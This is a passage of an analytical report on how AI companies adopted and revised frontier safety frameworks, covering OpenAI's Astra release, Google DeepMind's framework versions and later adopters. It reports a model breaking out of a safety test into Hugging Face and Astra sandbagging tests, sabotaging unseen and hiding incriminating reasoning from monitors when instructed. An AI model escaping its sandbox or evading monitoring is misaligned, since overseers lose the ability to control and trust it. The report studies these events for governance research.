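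OpenAI's monitoring was not running on the model that broke into Hugging Face in July. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI had focused its monitoring on models its staff were using and on frontier training runs, which it considered riskiest. The requirement in version 2 of the framework covered "large-scale internal deployment". A safety test is arguably not a deployment, so OpenAI could have met the requirement without monitoring the agents that escaped.

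The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says that the team remains (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*). Disbanding it would have broken the first version of the framework, which made the team responsible for running tests and writing monthly reports, but version 2 assigns no duties to a team of that name.

### Astra and the rule to halt

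For most of 2025 and early 2026, the framework led to warnings and extra safeguards. In December 2025, for example, OpenAI said that its coming models would probably pose a High cybersecurity risk and that it would set up a council of outside security experts (Axios, *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says*, 2025). In August 2026, the framework slowed a model down.

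On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, a model then still in development. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) described pausing internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and monitoring all use of Astra as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown as a requirement of the framework.

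OpenAI had separately paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes "great cost and delays" to the new security work. The monitoring alone adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of whatever it covers. OpenAI therefore gave up something substantial, but it is hard to know how much of this the framework caused, because the threshold and the break-in came within weeks of each other and the break-in had put the company under intense scrutiny.

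OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was Critical. In tests, the model had found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and combined them to take control of the computer running it. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning.

OpenAI justified the release by citing layers of safeguards. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to jailbreak it for cyberattacks, compared with 59% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and separate classifiers screened what got through. OpenAI also built a test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that had led to the break-in, adding tempting targets in the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol pursued those targets in 56% of runs without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. OpenAI initially gave the most advanced cyber features only to a small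 group of testers, and admitted that this limit would also block some legitimate defensive work (Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026)).

One of those layers was weakening, however. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model, reported that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to reveal incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and could sometimes carry out sabotage unseen. OpenAI stressed that most of these results came from tests in which it had instructed the model to hide, and that Astra was otherwise better behaved.

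It is harder to tell whether OpenAI followed its own rule. Version 2 required it to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI had never specified any, and had written that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. It could argue that Astra was only a suspected case until 1 September and that by then it had published the new requirements. But the *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May, describes a practice of treating a model as over a threshold when the company can't rule it out. By that standard, the halt should have begun on 7 August. OpenAI instead paused only the work that failed its new security requirements, which did slow development and may have been sensible, but was not the halt it had promised.

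It also fell short of what OpenAI had imagined in 2023. The first version gave the example of a forecast that a model would reach critical cyber ability within six months. In that case, the company would stop training until safeguards reduced the risk, and an outside audit would confirm this before the model reached the critical level. With Astra, the decisive test results came in over a few days, when the model may already have reached that level.

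OpenAI said on 18 August that it would revise the framework to cover training as well as release, but it does not appear to have published version 3 by early December. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, explains the company's safeguards at each stage, from sandboxes during research to monitoring after release. For now, the standard for Critical models is spread across posts like this one, which OpenAI wrote after it had such a model.

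## Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework

Google DeepMind published its safety framework on 17 May 2024, eight months after Anthropic and five months after OpenAI. But Google DeepMind's researchers had worked out many of the ideas behind such a policy by May 2023. In the year it took the company to turn those ideas into a policy, both rivals published theirs and governments organized two AI summits.

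### The research plan of May 2023

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) described how developers could test models for dangers on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Ten of the 21 authors worked at Google DeepMind. The others included Jack Clark of Anthropic, Paul Christiano of ARC, and two people from OpenAI.

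"Model evaluation for extreme risks" proposed that developers test both what a model could do and what it tended to do, since a model that knows how to break into computers is less worrying if it reliably refuses to. The paper listed nine dangerous capabilities, including deception, hacking, getting hold of weapons and spreading copies of itself. Developers would test smaller models before a large training run, then test the new model at regular intervals during the run.

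The researchers said a developer should delay or pause training if the results were bad enough. To make this feasible, a company should have other useful work ready for the idle chips and avoid promising customers or investors a particular model by a particular date. The researchers also urged developers to write internal policies for responding to test results, four months before Anthropic published one. But they didn't specify which results should lead to a delay or pause.

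Work on the paper began before the busiest months of the 2023 surge. Shevlane and colleagues thank the participants in two events that February, an online discussion of the paper's topic and a workshop on testing for dangerous capabilities. ChatGPT had been out for two or three months by then, but GPT-4 and the pause letter had not yet appeared. Kahn (2023), in *Top A.I. companies are getting serious about A.I. safety*, reports that protesters picketed Google DeepMind's London headquarters around the time the paper came out, which was too late to have prompted it. Kahn found the paper's details less interesting than the evidence that competing labs were still working together on safety.

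Google credits eight people with developing the first version of the framework. Two of them, Lewis Ho and Sebastian Farquhar, co-wrote the 2023 paper, and three others are thanked in it for their help. Allan Dafoe, another co-author of the paper, helped lead the work on the framework. Staff initiative therefore explains much of the framework's content, but these researchers had already asked for internal policies in May 2023, and Google DeepMind took a year to publish one.

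### How version 1.0 worked

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* centers on "critical capability levels", its name for capability thresholds. To set one, staff work out how a model could cause severe harm, then identify the least it would have to be able to do. Version 1.0 had seven of these levels in four areas:

- Autonomy: renting computers and running more copies of itself on them.
- Biology: helping a non-expert make a known biological threat, or helping an expert develop a new one.
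- Cybersecurity: fully automating attacks on poorly defended organizations, or helping an amateur carry out a severe attack, such as one on critical infrastructure.
- AI research: making algorithms improve about three times as fast, or automating the research entirely at a fraction of the human cost.

Google planned "early warning" tests to flag a model while it was still at least a factor of six in effective compute below a dangerous capability level. Effective compute counts better training methods as well as raw computing power. Google aimed to run the tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress.

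Anthropic had aimed for the same margin but promised to test after every fourfold increase. Suppose again that a model becomes dangerous at 120 units and the alarm level is 20. Google might test at just under 20 units, find nothing, and test again at just under 120, when the model would be almost dangerous. That schedule left almost no room for a late test or a wrong estimate of the danger point. After the same first test, Anthropic would test again at just under 80.

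Google also described five levels of security for model weights and four levels of safeguards for models in use. The strongest security level would keep the weights generally inaccessible to people, on specially protected hardware. But Google left matching these levels to the capability thresholds for later. Version 1.0 was therefore an incomplete if-then commitment, because it didn't state which protections each threshold required. For example, nobody outside the company could look up how well Google had to protect a model that could help an amateur make a pathogen.

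The framework's wording on pausing was much softer than Anthropic's. If a model triggered the warning before its safeguards were ready, Google DeepMind "would put on hold further deployment or development, or implement additional protocols". One such protocol was a more precise test. Anthropic's first policy also let it write better tests, but it had to stop training while it did so unless its security was already good enough, whereas Google DeepMind could keep training. Either response had to ensure that no model reached a critical level without "appropriate" security, but Google DeepMind hadn't defined what was appropriate.

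### Staff, rivals and the Seoul summit

According to Google DeepMind's own account, *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024), the framework built on the company's research into dangerous capabilities and followed "the emerging approach of Responsible Capability Scaling". The British government used that term for the policies it requested before the Bletchley summit. In a footnote to the framework, Google cites the British guidance first, then the proposal by ARC Evals (now METR), Anthropic's policy and OpenAI's. Google also thanks METR for its expertise.

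Anthropic claims that OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed its lead "within a few months". That timing is a stretch for Google, but the text of Google's framework is better evidence of Anthropic's influence than the dates are. Google's framework schedules tests by effective compute and includes a three-month testing interval and a sixfold safety margin, as Anthropic's policy does. So many similarities are unlikely to be a coincidence, although METR's staff had worked on the general idea and could have passed on some of the details.

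But Google didn't need Anthropic to give it the basic idea. Clark and Christiano had co-authored a paper led by Google DeepMind that set out much of it, so people at several labs were developing it together before any company had a policy. Anthropic more plausibly influenced Google's decision to have a framework and the form it took. By January 2024 both of Google DeepMind's closest rivals had published frameworks, which made its lack of one conspicuous.

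The Seoul summit best explains the exact date. Albergotti (2024), in *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models*, reported that Google published the framework days before the summit and planned to discuss it there. The document also looks unfinished. Google called it "exploratory", had not yet matched safeguards to thresholds, and aimed to put it into effect by early 2025. *DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, an outsider's forum post from the time, expressed the hope that the company had rushed to publish before Seoul and would soon share something stronger. The suggestion that Google rushed is a reasonable guess.

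Google DeepMind also had a technical reason to publish that spring. Its Frontier Safety Team had recently built a set of tests and tried them on Google's best models, and a framework that relies on early warning tests is more credible once some exist. But no alarming result seems to have forced the decision, since Dragan and colleagues described the risks as "beyond the reach of present-day models".

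Google may also have been considering proposed legislation. Albergotti noted that a California bill by Senator Scott Wiener would require companies to evaluate a model's dangers before training it, and that Google's framework was the first he had seen that might make compliance possible. There is no evidence that Google wrote the framework for that purpose.

Google DeepMind would probably have published some framework without the 2023 surge, because it had the researchers and the tests, and Anthropic would probably have published a policy anyway. Without the surge there would have been no Seoul summit in May 2024, so the framework would have come out later, though probably by no more than six months. The surge is therefore a less clear cause of the framework than of the White House commitments.

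### The versions of 2025 and 2026

Google published version 2.0 on 4 February 2025, a week before the Paris summit, as Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025) noted. Two more versions followed, in September 2025 and April 2026.

| Subject | 1.0 (May 2024) | 2.0 (February 2025) | 3.0 (September 2025) | 3.1 (April 2026) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misuse | Biology, cyberattacks, autonomy | Adds chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons; drops autonomy | Adds manipulation | Adds a lower threshold for weapons |
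| Misaligned models | Left for later | Two thresholds, with monitoring of the model's written reasoning | Same two thresholds, "illustrative only" | One lower threshold, with periodic risk assessments |
| Testing | After a sixfold rise in effective compute or three months of fine-tuning progress | "Regularly" | Before a new frontier model's first outside release, then after significant gains | Similar, with an exception for small, low-risk releases |
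| Alarm before safeguards are ready | Put work on hold or add protocols | The plan "may involve" a hold | No mention of a hold | No mention of a hold |
| Security at weapons and cyber thresholds | Not assigned | RAND level 2 | RAND level 2 | Level 2 with extra protection |

The most important addition in version 2.0 was a section on "deceptive alignment", the danger that an AI system deliberately undermines human control. Google proposed using software to monitor a model's written reasoning for signs of this once the model was capable enough. It admitted it had no established answer for models that could evade this monitoring. Google DeepMind (2025) called the approach "industry leading" when it announced the change. Seven months later, it labeled the section illustrative and set no rule for what risk was acceptable. Google took a firmer position again in version 3.1, promising to apply more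 safeguards if an assessment finds the risk from internal use unacceptable.

Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) also matched security levels to its thresholds, which made the policy easier to check. But for weapons and cyberattacks, Google recommended only level 2 on RAND's scale, whereas the first step above ordinary corporate security in version 1.0 had corresponded roughly to level 3. Google reasoned that the amateurs most likely to benefit from a model's help with weapons probably couldn't steal the model. Version 3.1 added measures against insiders and well-funded criminals, which suggests that Google had come to think level 2 was not enough.

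Version 1.0 had a threshold for models that could help experts develop new biological threats. Version 2.0 dropped it with little notice and mentioned only help for people with few resources. Google also stopped specifying how often it would test, and wrote that its adoption of the protocols "may depend" on whether other organizations adopted similar ones.

Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) no longer included this condition, but it let competitors affect Google's decisions in other ways. If another public model is equally capable and poorly protected, Google can count that as a reason to think its own release adds little risk. Google can also judge its security adequate if it matches what others apply to similar models. If every company used this rule, poor security across the industry would count as adequate. Version 2.0 already allowed a similar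 comparison for security, so the comparison with competitors was new in version 3.0 only for release decisions, although *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* treats it as new overall.

The definitions also became vaguer. In February 2025, one threshold for AI research was progress at about twice the 2020 to 2024 rate, but by September it was progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Google DeepMind (2025) said it had "sharpened" its definitions to identify the threats that most needed strict oversight. A definition without a number may describe the concern better, but outsiders will find it harder to show that a model has crossed the threshold. Companies have a legal reason to prefer such wording, since California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework.

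Some rules became stricter. Version 2.0 required an approved safety case, a written argument that the risk is low enough, before Google made a model at a critical level generally available. Version 3.0 extended this to other outside releases and, for models that speed up AI research, to large-scale use inside Google. In version 3.1 (*Frontier Safety Framework*, 2026), Google DeepMind removed the words "for example" from its conditions for acceptable risk and published a list of its changes. But it also replaced a promise to update the framework every year with a promise to review it.

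These revisions don't follow Anthropic's closely. Google weakened its wording on pauses a year before Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Google added manipulation to its framework five months after OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, so it wasn't copying OpenAI either. European law is a likelier influence on version 3.0, which uses the AI Act's terms "systemic risk" and "high-impact capabilities". OpenAI's framework for European and Californian law also uses the phrase "harmful manipulation".

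The framework also became less clear about who at Google makes the decisions. Version 2.0 named three internal councils that could approve a response to an alarm, but version 3.0 referred only to the "appropriate governance function". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave Google DeepMind 12% for governance, compared with 49% for Anthropic and 35% for OpenAI. The scores measure what companies commit to in writing, so Google's internal controls could be better than its score suggests. Google added a section on governance in version 3.1. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, described that section as thin. It rated the update as an improvement overall but criticized the framework for still leaving too much to the company's own judgment.

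### The late model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. The company described the March release as experimental. In an open letter in August, a group of British legislators accused Google of breaking the promises it had made in Seoul. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that outside testers had checked the model.

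The legislators could find little to use in the framework itself. In version 2.0, Google had promised only that it would "aim to" tell governments about a model that posed a serious, unmitigated risk to the public, and it had set no deadline for publishing test results. Google's stricter review before release covered only "general availability", which it defined as public release for production use without significant restrictions. A company could argue that an experimental model fell outside that definition even if many people were using it.

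Two years earlier, Google's own researchers, Shevlane and colleagues, had proposed that developers share their risk assessments before a release, so that auditors, regulators or the public could criticize them early enough to make a difference. Google closed part of the gap in September 2025, a month after the letter, by requiring a risk assessment for a new frontier model's first outside release, whatever the company calls that release. It did not promise to publish the assessment by the day of the release, either then or in version 3.1.

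## Which companies adopted safety frameworks, when, and at whose request

Google DeepMind was the third company to publish a detailed safety framework. Nine more had published one by March 2025, but several well-known developers still had none in mid-2026. All of these companies were exposed to the same surge of attention. If public worry alone had led companies to write frameworks, we would expect them to have written them at about the same time, or the companies best known to the public to have gone first.

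Opinion varied between countries, but not enough to explain such large gaps in adoption. The UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* (2023) describes a nine-country survey in which most people in every country wanted independent experts to test powerful AI, from 59% in Japan to 76% in Britain and Singapore. France was one of the nine, but the French company Mistral has no safety framework.

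### The British request before Bletchley

In September 2023 Michelle Donelan, Britain's technology secretary, asked leading AI companies to publish their safety policies before the summit. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI did so on 27 October, five days before it began, and Inflection also responded. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) lists the nine areas officials asked about, including the security of model weights, labels for AI-generated material and audits of training data.

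The area closest to a safety framework was "responsible capability scaling". UK officials wanted each company to decide in advance which risks it would monitor, whom it would notify if it found them, and at what level of dangerous capability it would slow down or pause. ARC Evals had proposed much the same a month earlier. But the government didn't press hard. It described its paper on good practice as a point of reference and thought companies were best placed to judge which practices applied to them.

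That paper listed 42 practices, which outsiders could use to grade the companies' answers. In *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues gave a company two points for each practice it clearly met, one for each it might meet and none for each it failed. Anthropic scored 82%, Google DeepMind and Microsoft 75%, OpenAI 74%, Amazon 58% and Meta 48%. Meta lost points mainly on protecting its model weights and preventing misuse. It let anyone download the weights of its main models, so it could not credibly promise to protect them. Amazon gave a short answer and did not commit to outside audits.

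The government released the 42 practices on the same day as the companies' answers, so the companies may not have seen the list when they wrote them. Some practices were too vague to separate good answers from bad ones. For example, all six companies got credit for doing research to advance AI safety, while none met the practice of preparing to withdraw a model quickly after serious misuse.

Only Anthropic had a policy on capability scaling. Google DeepMind was still preparing its approach for future models, and Microsoft referred to the policy that OpenAI was planning to write. Companies responded to the British request by describing what they already did, but none is known to have written a complete framework in the month or so they had to answer.

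### The promise at Seoul

The British and South Korean governments got much more specific safety pledges from 16 companies at the Seoul summit on 21 May 2024. Nine of the companies were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, Zhipu from China, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates.

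In the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company promised to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" by the next summit, in France. The framework would set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable unless reduced, give examples of such situations, and explain what the company would do if a model reached a threshold. In the extreme case, the company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". Outsiders were supposed to be able to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold.

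The signatories also reaffirmed eight existing practices, from red-teaming to work on the world's greatest challenges. These are the eight White House commitments of 2023, in the same order. At Seoul the two governments added a requirement missing from the White House list, that companies say in advance what would make a model too dangerous to release. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had policies of this kind, and British officials had noted in 2023 that several companies were putting the idea into action. The governments were now asking the rest of the industry to adopt an idea that a few labs and researchers had developed.

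The text gave companies wide discretion. They chose their own thresholds, with government advice "as appropriate", and could change their approach later if they publicly explained why. They could also withhold sensitive commercial information. Nobody set a penalty for missing the deadline. The commitments applied only to models that matched or exceeded the most advanced ones, so a company some way behind the leaders could argue that a framework would not apply to any of its models.

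The companies' statements in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) suggest that they saw the commitments differently. Anna Makanju of OpenAI presented them as a way to spread practices like OpenAI's existing framework. Nick Clegg of Meta talked about the company's new open model and the value of giving people access to the technology. Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, welcomed a growing focus on "the most pressing concerns", among which he listed misinformation, data security and bias. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of Inflection, said he looked forward to discussing "our safety framework" in France. Inflection never published one, though Microsoft had already hired most of its staff by then.

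Governments did follow up. McDermid (2024) describes a conference in Berkeley that November, led by the UK AI Safety Institute, where companies presented the frameworks they were developing. The UK government also added signatories to its list as late as 7 February 2025, days before the Paris summit. Companies seem to have found it easier to promise a document than to give governments access to their models. Four developers had agreed at Bletchley to let governments test models before release, but three of them had not given the British institute that access by late April 2024, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

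### Who published, and what they promised

METR found that only three of the signatories already had detailed policies, but by March 2025 it counted twelve companies with frameworks. The International AI Safety Report found that more than half of the companies with frameworks had announced them in 2025, so at least seven of the nine new companies must have published theirs in the first three months of that year. At a steady rate after Seoul, only about three of the nine would have published in those months.

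Twenty companies had signed the commitments by then. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* names six that have not published a framework: 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM summarized its existing rules for managing AI, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, but METR does not count either as a framework for severe risks. By that count, ten of the 16 original signatories delivered what they had promised, as did two companies that signed later, the chipmaker Nvidia and the coding start-up Magic.

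In the table below, "consumer exposure" means how familiar the public is with a company's products, and the column on founders and teams refers to people known for working on catastrophic risks from AI. Both are rough judgments.

| Company | First framework | Nearest summit | Safety-focused founders or team | Consumer exposure | Promise to halt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | September 2023 | Six weeks before Bletchley | Both | Low in 2023 | Training and release, until 2026 |
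| OpenAI | December 2023 | Six weeks after Bletchley | Both | Very high | Development and release |
| Google | May 2024 | Four days before Seoul | Team | Very high | A hold or extra measures; no mention of a hold since September 2025 |
| Meta | Around February 2025 | Paris | Not known for either | Very high | Development and release; weaker since 2026 |
| Amazon | Around February 2025 | Paris | Not known for either | High, but mostly as a shop | Release only |
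| Microsoft | By March 2025 | Paris | Relied partly on OpenAI's | High | Development and release |
| Nvidia | By March 2025 | Paris | Not known for either | Low | Development, "when necessary" |
| xAI | Draft by March 2025, final version in August | Paris | Founder | High, through X | Release only |
| Mistral | None | Signed at Seoul | Not known for either | Moderate | Only by signing at Seoul |
| Zhipu (now Z.ai) | None | Signed at Seoul | Team by 2026 | Mostly in China | Only by signing at Seoul |
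| Alibaba | None | Did not sign | Team by 2026 | Very high in China | No framework |
| DeepSeek | None | Did not sign | Not known for either | High since 2025 | No framework |

Some companies that met the deadline left out elements they had promised to include. In December 2025 METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks, conditions for halting deployment in nine and conditions for halting development in eight. Only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42 appear on all three of METR's lists, and Google's framework no longer mentioned a halt by then.

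Microsoft made one of the clearest promises. If it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently reduce, it will "pause development and deployment" until better safeguards exist. Amazon promised only not to deploy a model with such a risk, which would let it keep the model and go on improving it. Nvidia mentioned mechanisms for pausing development but set no capability threshold for using them.

Meta started from particular catastrophes, such as a fully automated break-in at a large company with good security, and worked out what a model would have to do to cause one. It would not release a model that gave attackers significant help, and it would stop developing one that would "uniquely enable" a complete attack if it couldn't reduce the risk. Because of the word "uniquely", a model might not qualify if a competitor's could already do the same thing. Meta would also check whether an attacker still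 faced other obstacles, such as a step the model could not help with. If so, it would add them to its scenarios and reclassify the model.

Cohere's framework had none of METR's three elements. It dealt mostly with problems such as malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory results, much as Gomez's remarks at Seoul had suggested. Cohere dismissed the risk of AI copying itself as too poorly supported by research. The deadline evidently got companies to publish frameworks more reliably than it got them to include the content governments had asked for.

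### What the order of publication suggests

The cluster of frameworks published before the Paris summit is strong evidence that governments influenced the later companies. Meta began its framework by describing it as in line with the commitments it "signed in May 2024" (Meta). There is little sign that Meta, Amazon or Nvidia had been planning a framework before governments asked for one. The surge was probably necessary for these companies' frameworks, because without it there would have been no Bletchley summit and so no Seoul commitments.

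The American companies published their frameworks just after Trump had returned to office and revoked Biden's order on AI, so fear of the federal government is unlikely to have been their main reason. A likelier reason is that they had publicly promised to publish by a set date, and their competitors were about to keep the same promise. Regulation elsewhere may also have contributed. California now requires large developers to publish frameworks, so these companies would eventually have had to write one even if they had ignored the Seoul commitments. But without the 2023 surge of attention to AI risk, California might not have passed that law either.

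All twelve companies that published frameworks had signed the Seoul commitments, while Alibaba and DeepSeek neither signed nor published. Signing may have led companies to publish, but we would see the same pattern if only companies willing to publish had signed, which weakens the evidence somewhat. This selection explains the timing less well, since a company that wanted to publish for its own reasons had no need to wait for February.

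A government deadline can't explain Anthropic's policy in the same way, and it only partly explains OpenAI's and Google's. These three companies had staff who had worked on catastrophic risk for years, but they also had the strongest models. Pressure from insiders and technical progress could therefore explain the order of adoption equally well. The comparison can't separate the two explanations because there were only three early adopters, and no company in the table had a large safety team but weak models in 2023, or very strong models but nobody working on catastrophic risk.

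xAI is a useful test of how much a founder's beliefs matter. Elon Musk had warned about AI for years and signed the letter calling for a pause. His company had Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, as its safety adviser. Yet xAI had only a draft framework around the time of the Paris summit and did not finish it until August 2025, almost two years after Anthropic published. In Hendrycks's statement at Seoul, he hoped the commitments would lay the groundwork for regulation, so there was at least one person around Musk who wanted strong rules.

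Musk founded xAI only in 2023, and it had a draft framework within about two years, whereas Anthropic took more than two and a half years to publish its first policy. But Anthropic had to help develop the idea, which xAI could then copy. Google, by contrast, had no founder known for warning about catastrophe, but it did have a group of researchers who had done the research behind its framework. Having a team that can design the tests and argue for a policy inside the company seems to matter more than what the founder says in public.

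Meta's record is the hardest to explain if public pressure drove adoption. Billions of people used its products, and it had been criticized for years over social media. Yet it gave the weakest of the six graded answers in 2023 and published its framework nine months after Google. Nvidia, whose customers are mostly other businesses, published around the same time as Meta. Anthropic was little known to the public when it published the first framework.

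A defender of the public-pressure account could say that Meta felt the pressure but had an unusually strong reason to resist it. Meta's strategy depended on publishing model weights, and many safeguards in these frameworks stop working once anyone can download and alter the model. Most of the companies that never published a framework also release open weights. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports Mistral's response that its customers can build the controls they need, and that it is also dangerous for a few companies to decide in private what is safe for everyone. This is a reasonable argument for a different sort of framework, but it doesn't explain why Mistral published none after promising to, particularly when Meta and Nvidia, which also release open models, published theirs. Mistral faced little consequence for missing the deadline,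 even though the deadline was for a summit in its own country.

Much of what the later companies wrote imitated earlier frameworks. Microsoft rated models low, medium, high or critical and aimed to keep them at medium after adding safeguards, as OpenAI had in 2023. Naver planned to test every three months, or sooner if performance rose sixfold, the same two intervals as in Google's first framework. Amazon wrote of "Critical Capability Thresholds", close to Google's own term. METR also published sample frameworks and offered advice, and the research group SaferAI helped G42 with its framework. The most likely explanation is that governments got most of the nine newcomers to publish frameworks, which the companies based on those of the early adopters.

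A government explanation also loosely fits the Chinese companies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba's cloud division had signed Chinese safety commitments from July 2025 but had no frameworks of their own. Its reviewers thought these companies largely left safety to government guidance. Zhipu was the only Chinese signatory at Seoul, where its chief executive called strong safety measures "imperative". Zhipu may have cared less about a promise to foreign governments than about what Chinese officials wanted, but no direct evidence of its reasons is public.

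### Whether early adopters wrote stricter policies

SaferAI made the most detailed comparison of the twelve frameworks, in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. It scored each framework from 0 to 100% on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A firm promise scored higher than a statement that the company "may consider" something. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups.

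| Company | Governance | Reducing risks | Analyzing risks and setting limits | Identifying risks | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% | 18% |
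| Amazon | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% | 18% |
| xAI | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% | 16% |
| Nvidia | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% | 16% |
| Magic | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% | 11% |
| Naver | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% | 8% |

These scores are low, but SaferAI deliberately chose a standard that no AI company had yet tried to meet. It calculated that a company could score 54%, three times the median of 18%, by copying the best answer any competitor had given on each criterion. All the companies were weak at looking for dangers nobody had yet identified, and none scored as high as 25% on defining how much risk it would accept.

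The three early adopters average 29% in SaferAI's scores and the other nine average 16%, but Anthropic and OpenAI account for nearly all of the difference. Google, the third to publish, scored slightly below Meta and G42, though its one-point gap with Meta is too small to mean much when the scores depend on judgment. SaferAI gave Meta credit for describing how a catastrophe might happen and for planning to monitor models after release, and marked Google down for wording that left it free to decide later.

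SaferAI's results have several other limits. It scored only what companies wrote in their frameworks, so a careful company with a brief document would score badly. It checked whether a company described a process, not whether the process was any good. A company could gain points for having a threshold even if the threshold was far too high. SaferAI had also helped write G42's framework, which it disclosed, and that framework came third.

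More importantly for judging early adopters, SaferAI scored the versions in force during its study rather than the original ones. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2, from May 2025, which still included the promise to pause that the company dropped in February 2026. Early adopters had also had more time to strengthen or weaken their documents.

The Future of Life Institute gave higher grades for safety frameworks to companies that published theirs earlier. In order of publication, Anthropic got a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. But the institute's seven reviewers could weigh the evidence as they liked, and a company's reputation may have affected their grades. Axios pointed out that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic risk and that several reviewers share its concerns.

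The original texts are clearer evidence than either set of scores. Anthropic wrote the firmest promise to pause, OpenAI wrote a somewhat weaker one three months later, and Google wrote a much softer one five months after that. But Meta and Microsoft, which published around the Paris summit, both used firmer language than Google's in promising to stop development. Governments had asked for this kind of promise in the Seoul text, so they may have made some later policies stricter, as well as getting companies to publish them sooner.

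Promising to stop was also easier for a company that did not expect to reach a threshold soon. Barnes had predicted in 2023 that labs would accept conditional promises for this reason. Microsoft still relied heavily on OpenAI's models when it published its framework, and Amazon sold access to Anthropic's, so both had less to lose from a rule about their own most advanced systems.

### Meta and xAI since their first frameworks

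On 8 April 2026 Meta replaced its framework with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which it called "significantly updated and more rigorous" in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). The new framework added the loss of human control to the two dangers Meta already covered, cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons. Meta also published a safety report on its new model, Muse Spark.

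The new framework is more specific in places. Meta now tests for high cyber risk with simpler challenges first, and moves on to harder ones only if the model does well enough. For loss of control, it considers a model's tendencies as well as its abilities. But the Future of Life Institute noted that Meta disclosed no thresholds for chemical and biological weapons and gave its board no power over releases. The institute's reviewers also thought Meta had weakened its promise to pause, though they still moved the company from sixth place to fourth overall. "More rigorous" is a fair description of Meta's testing, but not of its plans for responding to a bad result.

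Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia are not in the institute's index, so its grades say nothing about how their policies have held up.

xAI's framework has the kind of numbers that critics want from other companies. To release a model, xAI requires it to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. The model must also be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether AI systems lie under pressure. An outsider could check at least the second result. But a model that lies 49% of the time would pass, and the first rule measures how often a model refuses, which says little about what someone could get out of it with a jailbreak. SaferAI gave xAI just 5% for reducing risks, the lowest score of the twelve, although it did fairly well at identifying them.

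xAI had included thresholds for dangerous capabilities in its draft. In July 2025 it released Grok 4, which did well enough on tests of hacking ability to exceed the draft's limits, and it published no model card with the results. The following month it finished the framework and left those thresholds out. The Future of Life Institute found that xAI had not updated the document by June 2026 and had named nobody with the authority to enforce it.

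## What other industries show about pledges made under threat of regulation

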